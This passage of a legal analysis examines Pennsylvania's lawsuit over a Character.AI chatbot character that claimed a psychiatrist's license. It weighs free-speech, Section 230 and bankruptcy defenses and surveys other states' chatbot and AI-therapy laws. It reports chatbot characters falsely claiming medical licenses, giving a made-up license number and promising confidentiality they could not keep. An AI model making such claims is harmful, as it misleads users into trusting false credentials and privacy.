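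Colorado argued that it was regulating medical treatment. The justices disagreed, 8 to 1, and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that speech does not become conduct just because a state calls it a treatment. He relied on *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 case about statements that California required crisis pregnancy clinics to make to clients. In that case, the Court refused to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with less protection, but it allowed states to require some factual disclosures in commercial speech such as advertising, and to regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally.

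*Chiles* makes it risky for the Department to argue that Emilie practiced medicine by mentioning depression and offering an assessment, because the company can reply that this was a conversation, whatever the Act calls it. Colorado had conceded that life coaches and other unlicensed people could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden Chiles to give. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will affect free speech challenges to laws on medical practice well beyond conversion therapy.

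The state can much more easily defend a ban on false license claims. The U.S. Supreme Court majority distinguished Colorado's law from traditional licensing laws, which set the qualifications a person needs before practicing. It also listed fraud among the few kinds of speech that states have long been able to restrict. A rule against falsely claiming a Pennsylvania medical license enforces a qualification requirement and doesn't favor any opinion about medicine.

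The state cannot ban a statement just because it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honors. The defendant had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor. The government cited old laws against fraud and defamation to argue for a general power to restrict false statements, but the justices refused to recognize one.

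Character Technologies could compare Emilie to that defendant. The investigator wasn't deceived, paid nothing and was using a site that labels its characters as fiction, so the conversation lacked the usual elements of fraud. Four justices in *Alvarez* suggested that the government could expose liars by publishing a database of medal winners. Pennsylvania already has a database of license holders, which the company could call a remedy that restricts no speech.

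The Department has good answers to this. The man on the water board was boasting, whereas a psychiatrist who gives a patient a license number is asking the patient to trust a medical judgment. The same four justices indicated that laws against impersonating government officials were still valid, and a claim to hold a state license also relies on the government's authority. The register is also a poor remedy if the software gives out a real doctor's number, as it apparently did to the television station WNEP.

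Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately in *Chiles* that the Colorado law favored one side of a debate. She thought a law that regulated the content of speech in doctors' and counselors' offices without favoring a side would raise "a different and more difficult question", and might not be subject to strict scrutiny. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, would have given states more freedom to regulate medical care. At least three justices therefore seem open to a rule like Pennsylvania's.

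One passage in the majority opinion helps the company instead. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and Gorsuch answered that such suits leave room for protected speech because the patient must prove an injury. Section 422.38 of the Medical Practice Act requires no proof of injury. The lack of an injury requirement would be a serious objection if the state used the section against medical conversation in general, but less serious if it used it only against false claims to hold a license. The petition's broadly worded request could cover both, and a narrower one would be easier to defend.

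### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. If a customer posts a false and damaging review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the customer but generally not the review site. Under the law, courts can't treat a site as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law also overrides conflicting state laws. Jordan Cohen, a health care lawyer at Akerman, told TechTarget that he expected the company to use this defense.

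The argument would be that Emilie is a user's post, because a user chose the name and wrote the description, and the company stored them and showed them to visitors, as a social media site does with a profile. On this view, any suit against the company for "allowing" the character is the kind that Section 230 was meant to prevent.

But Section 230 protects a site only from liability for information someone else provides, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. No user seems to have typed the license number PS306189. Cohen thought courts might hesitate to give chatbots broad protection because companies shape their models' output through extra training and standing instructions. He contrasted this with "someone posting an article on a server".

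The point is open to dispute because several people contribute to a chatbot's answer. The creator describes the character, the user asks the question, and millions of other writers produced the model's training text. A company could argue that its model only rearranges what these people provided, much as a search engine shows extracts from other people's pages. That argument is reasonable when the model summarizes a news article, but much less convincing when it invents a number that was in none of the material it received.

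The defense is also hard to reconcile with some versions of the free speech argument. If the company claims Emilie's words as its own expression, it can hardly call them someone else's information. Its lawyers in Florida avoided this conflict by relying on users' right to receive speech. Goldman points out that this meant they did not have to say whether the company was publishing anything.

### One conversation in three versions

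An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. A man in Erie visits a free companion site that labels its characters as fiction. He chooses "Dr. Hale, cardiologist", a character another user created, and types that his chest has felt tight all week when he climbs stairs. Dr. Hale replies that the man has probably strained a muscle and should rest.

In one version, the conversation ends there without any mention of a license. In another, the man says he has an appointment with his own doctor on Friday and asks whether Dr. Hale is really licensed in Pennsylvania, because then he could cancel it. Dr. Hale says yes and gives a false license number. In the third, the man begins by saying that he is writing a hospital drama and that Dr. Hale must claim a Pennsylvania license when asked. He then asks whether Dr. Hale is licensed and gets the same answer.

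The table shows how strong each of the company's arguments would be.

| The company's argument | No mention of a license | License claim after a sincere question | License claim on the user's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else is responsible | Fairly strong for the title, weak for the advice | Weak, because the model wrote the claim | Strong, because the user ordered the claim |
| The character is like an actor | Fairly strong | Weak, because the man has a real question | Very strong |
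| The user drew out the claim | Irrelevant | Weak, because he asked without instructing | Very strong |
| The disclaimer is enough | Fairly strong | Weak, because the answer contradicts it | Strong, though hardly needed |
| The First Amendment protects it | Strong for the advice, less so for the title | Weak | Strong, because nobody is deceived |
| Section 230 protects it | Fairly strong for the title, weak for the advice | Weak | Stronger, though the model still invented the number |

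The medical advice is equally bad in all three versions. If the man has heart disease, following the advice to rest could kill him. But the state's case is much weaker when Dr. Hale doesn't claim a license. The state could still point to the title "Dr.", which section 422.10 covers, but a user wrote that title for a fictional character. To challenge the advice itself, the Department would need to show that the conversation was medical practice and then address *Chiles*.

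The text of the Act may well cover Dr. Hale's claim in the hospital drama, since the character says it is authorized to practice. A lawsuit over the claim would be hard to justify, because the only person in the conversation asked the character to make it. White's conversation with Replika was fairly similar, since the Replika character refused to give advice until White told the character that it was a doctor. A case against Replika based on that conversation would be weaker than the one against Character.AI.

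Emilie's conversation most resembles the version with the sincere question. The investigator was pretending to be a patient, but he did not tell the character what to say, and the software would presumably have answered a real patient the same way. Dr. Jenna on Talkie also claimed a license without any known instruction to do so, which would make Talkie a more natural next target than Replika.

A court would have difficulty writing an order that forbids characters from claiming a license only when a user sincerely asks, because the software cannot reliably detect sincerity from text. The company could comply by preventing its characters from ever claiming a real state's license. The man writing the hospital drama would then lose a line of dialogue, and the company might object that the order restricted more speech than necessary. But he could still keep his cardiologist character and write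 the license number himself.

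## What enforcement has followed the first lawsuit

By early December 2026, seven months after the Department of State sued, there were no reports of a ruling on Emilie or of a second lawsuit from the task force. The biggest change was that the company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in October and is selling the site.

### What Shapiro and Schmidt promised

In his office's May announcement of the suit, Governor Shapiro promised that his administration would "not allow companies to deploy AI tools that mislead people" into thinking they are getting advice from a licensed medical professional. Schmidt promised to "continue to take action to protect the public from misleading or unlawful practices", whether people or new technologies were responsible.

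In these vows, neither man named another company, a number of cases or a date. People expected more lawsuits mainly because the administration called this one the "first enforcement action" from its investigation, and because officials indicated to White that more could follow. In June, when White asked about five other sites, Shapiro's spokesperson Rosie Lapowsky promised that Pennsylvania would keep "holding bad actors accountable", a phrase the governor had used in May.

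The state announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction against Character Technologies, which was the only commitment in the announcement that anyone can check. It also gave the task force the job of determining "appropriate enforcement actions", but the task force could decide that none were appropriate.

### What the state could do to a company

Pennsylvania has five main ways to act on a false license claim. The table uses medicine as the example, and most other licensed health professions have similar rules.

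| Tool | Legal basis | Who uses it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court petition | Section 422.38 of the Medical Practice Act | Licensing board or the Commissioner | An order to stop, with fines for contempt if the company disobeys |
| Civil penalty | The general statute on licensing boards (title 63, section 3108) | Licensing board | $10,000 per violation |
| Criminal prosecution | Medical Practice Act | Usually a county district attorney | A fine and up to about a year in jail |
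| Discipline of a license holder | Medical Practice Act | Licensing board | Loss of the license, plus a civil penalty |
| Consumer protection suit | Unfair Trade Practices and Consumer Protection Law | Attorney General | An order to stop, refunds, and $1,000 per willful violation, or $3,000 if the victim is 60 or older |

The Pennsylvania Department of State chose a court petition for its first case. Under the statute quoted in the petition, such cases follow the same procedure as any other injunction suit. The state can therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, but it must meet the usual tests, including showing that waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair.

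Pennsylvania case law makes that test easier for a state agency to meet. *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission v. Israel* (1947) concerned taxis that ran without the required state certificate. The state Supreme Court reasoned that when the legislature makes conduct unlawful, it has already decided that the conduct harms the public. The Department could make the same argument about practicing psychiatry without a license.

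A civil penalty case would start before the licensing board instead of a judge, and the company could appeal to Commonwealth Court. The size of the penalty would depend on how the board counted violations. The Department has published one conversation, which might support a fine of $10,000, or a few times that if the board counted the title and the license number separately. With 500 documented license claims, the maximum would be $5 million, but only the company has the records that would show whether there were that many.

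Criminal prosecution suits this problem badly. Prosecutors would have to charge the company or one of its officers over a sentence that a model generated and that probably nobody at the company had read. Criminal charges would better fit a person who typed a false license number into a character's description and used the character to collect fees from patients.

Discipline works only against real professionals, such as a psychiatrist who let a companion site attach her name and license number to a chatbot.

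The consumer protection law has a lower penalty per violation than the other civil tools, but it is better suited to a company with many users. The Attorney General can seek refunds for people who paid and act against chatbots that the licensing statutes barely cover, such as a "licensed life coach". To collect penalties, he would have to show that the company acted willfully. The Consumer Federation of America's 2025 letter might help if he could show that the company knew of it.

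### Referrals to the Attorney General

Under the agreement that the Pennsylvania Governor's Office announced in February, the Department enforces licensing law and Attorney General Dave Sunday enforces consumer protection law. The two offices refer cases to each other "when necessary".

Suppose a woman in Scranton pays for a subscription to talk to a character that calls itself a licensed life coach, then reports it through the Department's form. The Department has no life coaching board, so it could send her complaint to Sunday's office, which could seek refunds for her and other customers. Sunday's office could likewise send the Department a complaint about a chatbot posing as a nurse. If a character with paying users claimed to be a psychiatrist, both offices would have grounds to act and could sue separately over the same conversation.

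The agreement's "when necessary" wording doesn't require either office to refer anything, and the offices have published no criteria or deadlines. Pennsylvanians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so Shapiro cannot order Sunday to bring a case.

Sunday's office does not appear to have announced a case over a false license claim. In August 2026 he sued Snapchat, alleging that it misleads parents about mature content and uses features that encourage compulsive use among children, according to WHYY's *Pa. attorney general sues Snapchat for addictiveness and disappearing messages* (2026), but that case does not involve chatbots or licenses.

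### The court record since May

Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* lists the suit over Emilie as *Commonwealth v. Character Techs., Inc.* Character Technologies had 30 days to respond, until around the start of June, and risked losing by default if it missed the deadline. It presumably answered, since it had defended itself vigorously in Florida.

News and web searches on December 6, 2026 found no ruling or later filing in the case. The court's docket would be stronger evidence, because reporters seldom cover routine filings. They would be much more likely to cover an injunction, since many national outlets covered the suit when it was filed and Shapiro's office would have good reason to publicize a win.

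Seven months is not long for a civil case, but it is very long for a preliminary injunction, which is meant for urgent situations and which courts often decide within weeks. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office wrote in May that the state wanted a court order to "immediately stop the conduct". Either the Department never applied for a preliminary injunction, the court has not granted one, or a ruling went almost unnoticed. The first is the most likely, since the petition doesn't request one.

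### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware's federal bankruptcy court on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) reproduces a court notice with the case number, 26-11603. CBS News and other national outlets covered the filing the next day; the CBS report is *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

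In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It kept the site running but warned that the site would shut down unless a suitable buyer came forward.

Character.AI's operational problems look large enough to explain its bankruptcy even if regulators contributed little. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows AI lawsuits, relays 404 Media's account of a court declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on pay and benefits, or about $9.5 million a month combined. Its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, and as of August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

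Adams also cited legal costs, and the company had faced suits from bereaved families and from other states. Pennsylvania's suit asked for no money, so it can have added little beyond lawyers' fees and bad publicity. The smaller penalties, such as a $10,000 fine, would also have mattered little, because the company was losing more than that every hour.

### What bankruptcy does to the state's suit

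A bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company. The stay keeps the fastest creditor from taking everything before the others get a share. If Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy, a user suing it for $50,000 over bad medical advice would have to stop the lawsuit and file a claim in bankruptcy court.

Section 362(b)(4) of the federal Bankruptcy Code makes an exception for governments enforcing their "police and regulatory power", which covers laws that protect public health and safety. A state agency can start or continue such a suit and enforce the resulting orders, except for orders to pay money. Without this exception, a company could keep polluting a river by filing for bankruptcy.

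An important precedent on this exception is a Pennsylvania case, *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984). The state had gone to Commonwealth Court, the same court that has the Emilie case, to make a bankrupt coal company repair land it had mined. The repairs would use up money that could have gone to the company's creditors, but the federal appeals court for the region, which includes Delaware, let the state proceed. It reasoned that the order was meant to prevent future harm, and that the cost of obeying it did not make it a money judgment.

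The suit over Emilie fits the exception better than *Penn Terra* did. The Medical Practice Act protects patients, and the Department asked only for an order to stop. Complying would cost the company far less than restoring a strip mine would have cost Penn Terra. The petition looked rather mild in May because it didn't request a fine, but by October that had become an advantage. If the medical board had sought a civil penalty instead, it could probably still have had the amount set, but it would have had to wait with the other creditors to collect it.

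The bankruptcy therefore gave the Department no legal reason to drop its suit. The company also still had to obey the Medical Practice Act, because federal law requires a bankrupt company that is still in business to follow the laws of the states where it operates. But the bankruptcy may well have slowed the case. The company had lost many of its employees and was looking for a buyer, and the Department's lawyers may have seen little point in seeking an order against an owner that was about to sell. The early bankruptcy papers that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the lawsuits will be treated.

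### A new owner for the site

The auction ended in early December with two winners. According to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the website, the apps, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney won a $20 million deal that includes a license to some of the company's intellectual property.

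In *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, Faisal (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs is a new company that belongs to the venture fund of Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The sales still need the judge's approval. The court first scheduled the hearing for December 3 and 4, but Faisal reports that it is now set for December 7 and 8.

Character Technologies asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. This generally means that people with old claims against the company must seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The new owner would still have to follow licensing law. If Emilie is still on the site in January and tells someone in Erie that it holds a Pennsylvania license, the Department can sue Smirks and Pangs over that conversation.

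An order in the Department's existing suit against Character Technologies would not automatically bind a buyer that had no part in the case. Once the sale closes, Character Technologies could argue that the suit is moot because it would no longer have a site on which to practice medicine. The Department could ask Commonwealth Court to add the buyer to the case, or it could file a new petition.

The Department could also ask the bankruptcy judge to confirm in the sale order that the sale leaves the state's regulatory powers intact. Government agencies often request this in bankruptcies, and doing so would take little effort. The confirmation would stop the new owner from using the sale as a defense, though it would not settle whether the Medical Practice Act applies to fictional characters.

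The investigator would need to talk to Emilie again for a new petition. Adams told the bankruptcy court that the company had cut costs by adapting other developers' publicly available models instead of building its own. The model that now plays Emilie may not be the one that gave the investigator a license number, and the buyer may change it again.

### The users' chats

Pennsylvania's Attorney General has been involved in the bankruptcy, but over privacy. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) includes Pennsylvania among the 41 states whose attorneys general, along with the District of Columbia's, opposed the sale of users' data. The chat histories come from more than 21 million U.S. accounts, over 2.1 million of them held by minors (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). Before the auction, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million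 minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that a $10 million deal then on offer put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The dispute overlaps with the task force's subject because some of those chats were with supposed health professionals. When California's attorney general announced the objection, he said users, including minors, had shared personal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters. An earlier court notice from 39 states and the District of Columbia quoted a therapist character's promise to a tester: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites that promise in arguing that the court should pause the sale.

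A real therapist has a legal duty of confidentiality and can lose her license for breaking it, but the character had no such duty, and the company could put the conversation up for sale despite the character's promise. This injury is more concrete than any in Pennsylvania's petition, and it does not depend on whether the character's advice was good.

The same chats are also the best evidence of how often characters claim to be licensed. The Department has one conversation, while the company's records would show how many Pennsylvanians asked a character for its credentials and what answer they got. Deleting the records would protect users' privacy but destroy that evidence. A court could have the company search the chats for claims to hold a Pennsylvania license before deleting anything, and give the Department the relevant passages without users' names.

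### The other companion sites

The first lawsuit was the only known enforcement action as of December 6. No warning letter, settlement or penalty from the task force had been reported by then, although warning letters would be easy to miss because investigations are confidential. There also appears to have been no public action against Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika or Nomi after White's test in June.

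The suit may have had some effect beyond Character.AI, since Replika told White that it had acted on the concerns in it.

The Department could have filed more suits with little extra work. An investigator could repeat White's conversation with Dr. Jenna on Talkie in a few minutes, and the lawyers could reuse most of their first petition. The Department may have preferred to wait for a ruling, since nobody knows whether a Pennsylvania court will apply the Medical Practice Act to a chatbot character. A win against Character Technologies would put pressure on every other site. Filing several suits at once would also make a loss more damaging.

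That plan looks less sensible now than it would have in May, because the sale could end the case before a judge rules on the question. If that happens, the Department will have to bring the same untested argument against Smirks and Pangs or another company, and until then the other sites will have no ruling to obey.

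## Pennsylvania's chatbot bills and the approaches of other states

The task force relies on statutes written for human impostors. A new law that explicitly covered chatbots could have settled several of the arguments over Emilie in advance. One Pennsylvania bill originally included a clause that might have done so, but the clause was removed in June 2026, and the bill appears to have expired when the legislative session ended in November.

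### Shapiro's four proposals

In his February budget address, Shapiro asked legislators to require companies that run companion chatbots to verify users' ages and get parental consent for children. The companies would also have to detect when a child mentions self-harm or violence against others and direct the child to the authorities. They would have to remind users periodically that they are not talking to a human, and keep their chatbots from producing sexually explicit or violent content featuring children.

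None of these rules would stop a chatbot from claiming to have a license. The reminder rule comes closest, but Emilie could tell a user every ten minutes that it is software and still give out a Pennsylvania license number.

The omission fits the governor's legal position. He had just told legislators that he would argue such claims are already illegal, so he did not need to ask for a ban. Asking for one might have hurt the later lawsuit, because Character Technologies could have argued that the governor doubted that existing law covered chatbots. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office listed the same four proposals in March, when the task force was already reviewing cases.

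### House Bill 2006 and its missing clause

Representative Melissa Shusterman, a Democrat from Chester County, sponsored the main House bill on companion chatbots. She introduced it three months before Shapiro's speech, on November 6, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Pennsylvania House Bill HB2006*. Her original text barred AI companions from claiming or implying that they were licensed mental health professionals.

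That clause would have covered Emilie, and the state's lawyers would not have had to argue about what counts as practicing medicine. The word "implying" might also have extended it to a character that called itself a therapist and talked about its patients without mentioning a license, which Pennsylvania's current title laws may not cover. But the clause applied only to mental health, so it would not have covered a character posing as a cardiologist or a lawyer.

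In June 2026, a replacement text dropped the clause and raised the maximum penalty from $15,000 to $100,000 a day. It is unclear why the clause was dropped. The state had sued Character Technologies a few weeks earlier, and legislators may have thought the licensing statutes were enough, or they may have wanted a bill about children.

Business groups were lobbying against the bill at the time, but mainly for other reasons. NetChoice (2026), a trade association for internet companies, objected to vague duties, the size of the fines, and age checks that would make companies collect sensitive data from every user to identify minors. Riggleman (2026), writing for the Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry in *PA Chamber memo*, argued that the bill's broad definitions would put the state "out of step" with others that had recently passed AI safety laws.

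Dropping the clause put Pennsylvania at odds with the trend in other states on license claims. The law firm Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) had reported in April that a growing number of state statutes prohibit chatbots from impersonating doctors, lawyers or mental health providers, and that a proposed federal law, the CHATBOT Act, would do the same.

The House committee approved Shusterman's bill in late June, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Shusterman's AI chatbot safety bill reported out of committee*. The full House passed it 133 to 70 on September 28, with 30 Republicans joining all 103 Democrats. The Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *House passes kids' chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness* (2026) describes the passed version as a set of protocols, disclosures and safeguards, and mentions no rule on professional credentials. Representative Jason Ortitay,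 the senior Republican on the committee, called the bill "an important start" but worried that companies would end up keeping records of which users are children.

Under the bill, a single violation lasting 30 days could have cost a company $3 million, more than half of Character Technologies' revenue in its best month. A licensing board can currently impose at most $10,000 per violation. But the bill's larger fine would have applied to conduct other than posing as a doctor, and the Attorney General would have enforced it instead of the Department of State.

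House Bill 2100, a less prominent bill, was closer to the task force's work. It dealt with mental health chatbots and would have given duties to the Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs, which handles the licensing boards' daily business. LegiPlex lists the bill as related legislation.

### Two more bills and the end of the session

Tracy Pennycuick, a Republican from Montgomery County, sponsored the companion bill in the Senate, Senate Bill 1090. The Senate passed it on March 17 by 49 votes to 1. Attorney General Sunday, whose office would have enforced it, welcomed the vote the same day in his office's statement *Attorney General Sunday Reacts to Pa. Senate's Passage of Legislation* (2026).

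The Senate bill includes most of what Shapiro had asked for, in some form. According to BillTrack50's *PA SB1090*, operators would have to tell users that they are talking to an AI, refer people who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit material for minors. Users whom the operator knows or suspects to be minors would be reminded every three hours that the chatbot isn't human. The maximum fine would be $10,000 per violation, according to both BillTrack50 and the Altoona Mirror's *State Senate passes AI chatbot safety bill*.

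The summary does not list a ban on chatbots claiming to be licensed. Under the measures it does list, the state investigator, an adult, would have seen one more notice that Emilie was an AI. The site says it already displays such notices in every chat.

Companies might also have disputed whether the bill covered them. It defines a companion as a system that simulates a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue, and it excludes features of video games. Character Technologies' lawyers had compared its characters to video game characters in the Florida case. They could have made the same comparison here, although a site that consists of conversations does not fit the exclusion well.

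House Bill 1925 concerns real health care providers. Its sponsor, Arvind Venkat, is an emergency physician and a Democrat from Allegheny County. His bill would require hospitals and other facilities to tell patients when they use AI to make clinical decisions, such as when software helps read a scan. A human would have to review any decision to end a patient's benefits. The House passed the bill 144 to 59 around the start of October, according to the Chestnut Hill Local's *PA moves on AI use in healthcare*. The bill would not cover Emilie, because a companion site is neither a health care facility nor an insurer.

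None of the three bills appears to have become law. October 21 was the last day on which Pennsylvania legislators traditionally take significant votes (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *Lawmakers approve school cell phone ban but punt on skill games*, 2026), and only a few session days remained after the November election. The House bills had reached the Senate just three or four weeks before October 21. The Senate bill had gone to a House committee on March 18, and in May BillTrack50 still listed that as its latest step. Bills that have not passed by the end of the two-year session lapse. The session ended on November 30, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in January.

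Shapiro's own words also suggest that no companion chatbot bill had reached his desk by October 22. While signing a different AI bill that day, he said "we need to get real guardrails passed into law", according to WPXI's *Law requiring advertisers to disclose when they are using AI passes* (2026).

Both chambers had voted for chatbot rules by wide margins, so lack of support was plainly not the problem. The Democratic-controlled House and the Republican-controlled Senate each passed their own bill and sent it to the other chamber. The same thing happened on other subjects, such as data centers, that *Bipartisan bills set to fail as PA legislature wraps its session* (Caruso, Huangpu and White, 2026) describes as having support in both parties. On September 29, the day after the House vote, the committee Pennycuick chairs took up a bill on data center nondisclosure agreements, according to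 the Pennsylvania Senate's *Communications & Technology 2025-2026*.

The bill Shapiro did sign, Senate Bill 806, deals with deceptive advertising. From late December, an advertiser who uses AI-generated content in a way that misleads consumers about "the nature, origin or authenticity" of a product or service must disclose that the ad contains such content. The requirement might cover a companion site that advertised with an AI-generated video of a doctor. It probably doesn't cover what a character tells a user in a private chat, because the chat is the product, not an ad for it. A company that labeled the video as AI-generated would comply even if the doctor in it claimed to be licensed.

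### California's ban on implied licenses

California's AB 489 comes closest to addressing Pennsylvania's problem. Assembly Member Mia Bonta introduced the bill in February 2025 and told Vox (2025) it was "a no-brainer" that AI systems should not present themselves as licensed health professionals. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October, and it took effect in January 2026, four months before Pennsylvania sued a company based in California.

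According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, California's AB 489 forbids anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system from stating or implying that a licensed health care professional is providing its output. The law extends the state's existing rules on unlicensed health professionals to AI companies. The licensing boards enforce those rules, much as Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine is trying to enforce an older statute.

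California's wording would remove two of the Department's difficulties in the Emilie case. Pennsylvania has to persuade a judge that a software company can practice medicine and that the company is responsible for a character a user probably created. A California board would have to show only that the company developed or deployed the system and that the system's output implied it had a license. The board would not have to prove that mentioning depression to a sad man is a diagnosis.

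The law still lets companies argue that their characters are fiction. A companion site could say that nobody who chats with an AI character, under a notice that everything is invented, believes the answers come from a licensed professional. That argument is weakest when the character claims to hold a license and gives a license number. But a case about a character called "Dr. Hale" that never mentions a license would be harder to decide, in California too.

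AB 489 is also limited to health care. It does not cover chatbot characters that claim to be accountants or engineers, whereas Pennsylvania's Department of State can at least try to apply its statutes to those professions. Legislators elsewhere have begun to look beyond medicine. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) discusses tax preparation, legal services and financial advice alongside therapy as licensed work that people now ask AI to do.

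California passed a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in the same season. It sets rules on disclosure and on responding to users in crisis, but Epstein Becker Green notes that it sets no requirements for mental health care. Pennsylvania's two companion bills resemble SB 243. With the June change, Pennsylvania's legislators stopped pursuing anything like AB 489.

### States that ban AI therapy

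Seven states have restricted AI therapy services rather than chatbots' claims to be licensed. Ruder lists Illinois and Nevada, which acted in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, which acted in 2026. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, the bans rest largely on the states' power to license mental health professionals, the same power Pennsylvania relies on in its lawsuit.

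Illinois has such a ban. In the passage of the law quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), no "individual, corporation, or entity" may provide, advertise or offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Because the law names corporations, a company cannot argue in Illinois, as Character Technologies still can in Pennsylvania, that licensing laws apply only to human beings. The ban would also cover a company that hired untrained people to give therapy over the phone. The state's professional licensing department enforces the ban and can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

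Under a law like Illinois's, a free chatbot character that calls itself a therapist and spends an hour discussing the user's divorce could be illegal even if it never claims a license. Pennsylvania's statutes probably don't cover that character. The Illinois law would not cover a chatbot that falsely claims to be a licensed cardiologist, but Pennsylvania can already challenge that claim.

"Ban" is a loose label for these laws, because they forbid different things. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *6 states regulating AI in mental health*, Colorado requires a licensed professional to deliver psychotherapy, bars companies from marketing chatbots as equivalent to licensed therapists, and bars chatbots from implying that confidentiality rules protect what a patient tells them. The confidentiality provision addresses promises like the one a therapist character on Character.AI made to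 a tester, that anything shared would stay between them. Maine treats AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, so its ban draws on both licensing and consumer law.

Nevada's law forbids AI companies to represent that their system, or an avatar it uses, is a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor who provides mental health care. Quartz (2026) reports a maximum fine of $15,000 per violation, the same as in Shusterman's original bill.

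Utah's 2025 law allows mental health chatbots to operate as long as they disclose that they are software and protect the privacy of what users tell them. This is a more cautious intervention than a ban, and it leaves room for a well-tested product that might help people who can't find or afford a therapist. But the disclosure, like Shapiro's reminders, addresses whether the user is talking to a human and does not directly address whether the chatbot has a license.

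Character.AI would be hard to classify under all these laws because it sells entertainment, but its millions of characters include therapists. Fortune (2025) observed that some states regulate companion apps built for friendship without addressing mental health care, while Illinois and Nevada ban products that claim to provide treatment. A role-play site with a psychiatrist character fits both categories, and its lawyers will argue that it is a companion app.

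The table compares what a regulator could do under several of these measures if a character gave an adult a false license number.

| Measure | Conduct it bans | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Covers the false number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 489 | Implying that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output | Health licensing boards | Depends on the existing licensing law | Yes, in health care |
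| Illinois therapy law | Offering therapy, including by AI, without a licensed professional | State licensing department | $10,000 per violation | Only with an offer of therapy |
| Maine therapy law | Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional | Attorney General | As for other unfair trade practices | Only with an offer of therapy |
| New York companion law (from January 2027) | "Unsafe" features in chats with minors | Attorney General | Damages, shutdown of the chatbot and destruction of data | No |
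| Pennsylvania, House Bill 2006 (not enacted) | Operating without the required safeguards and disclosures | Attorney General | $100,000 a day per violation | Apparently not |
| Pennsylvania, Senate Bill 1090 (not enacted) | Operating without the required safeguards and disclosures | Attorney General | $10,000 per violation | Apparently not |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on October 28. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that the law defines a dozen unsafe features, including suggesting to a child that the chatbot is real. Its penalties are the harshest in the table, but the law would not help an adult who asked a chatbot character for its medical license.

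California may combine the two approaches. A 2026 bill, SB 903, would bar companies from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) recommended supporting the bill if it was amended. California is not on Ruder's November list, so the bill had probably not become law by then.

The therapy bans restrict a kind of conversation, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles* has made such restrictions harder to defend. AB 489 largely avoids this legal risk because it bans false claims to credentials. Shusterman's original clause also banned such claims, so its removal is harder to explain on legal grounds.

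These bills are a small share of those that states considered in 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. The same organization's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) puts limits on diagnosing, treating or posing as a licensed professional in a separate category from disclosure rules and protections for children. Pennsylvania's surviving bills were in the other two categories.

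### Cases under consumer law

A state can also treat a false license claim as a deceptive business practice, and Texas did so before Pennsylvania had a task force. In August 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. In his announcement, he said that chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals and made up qualifications. He also accused the companies of logging conversations that their chatbots had described as confidential. He sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are formal orders to hand over information.

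Those demands are an advantage over Pennsylvania's method because a company's records could show how often its chatbots claim to be licensed and whether anyone at the company knew.

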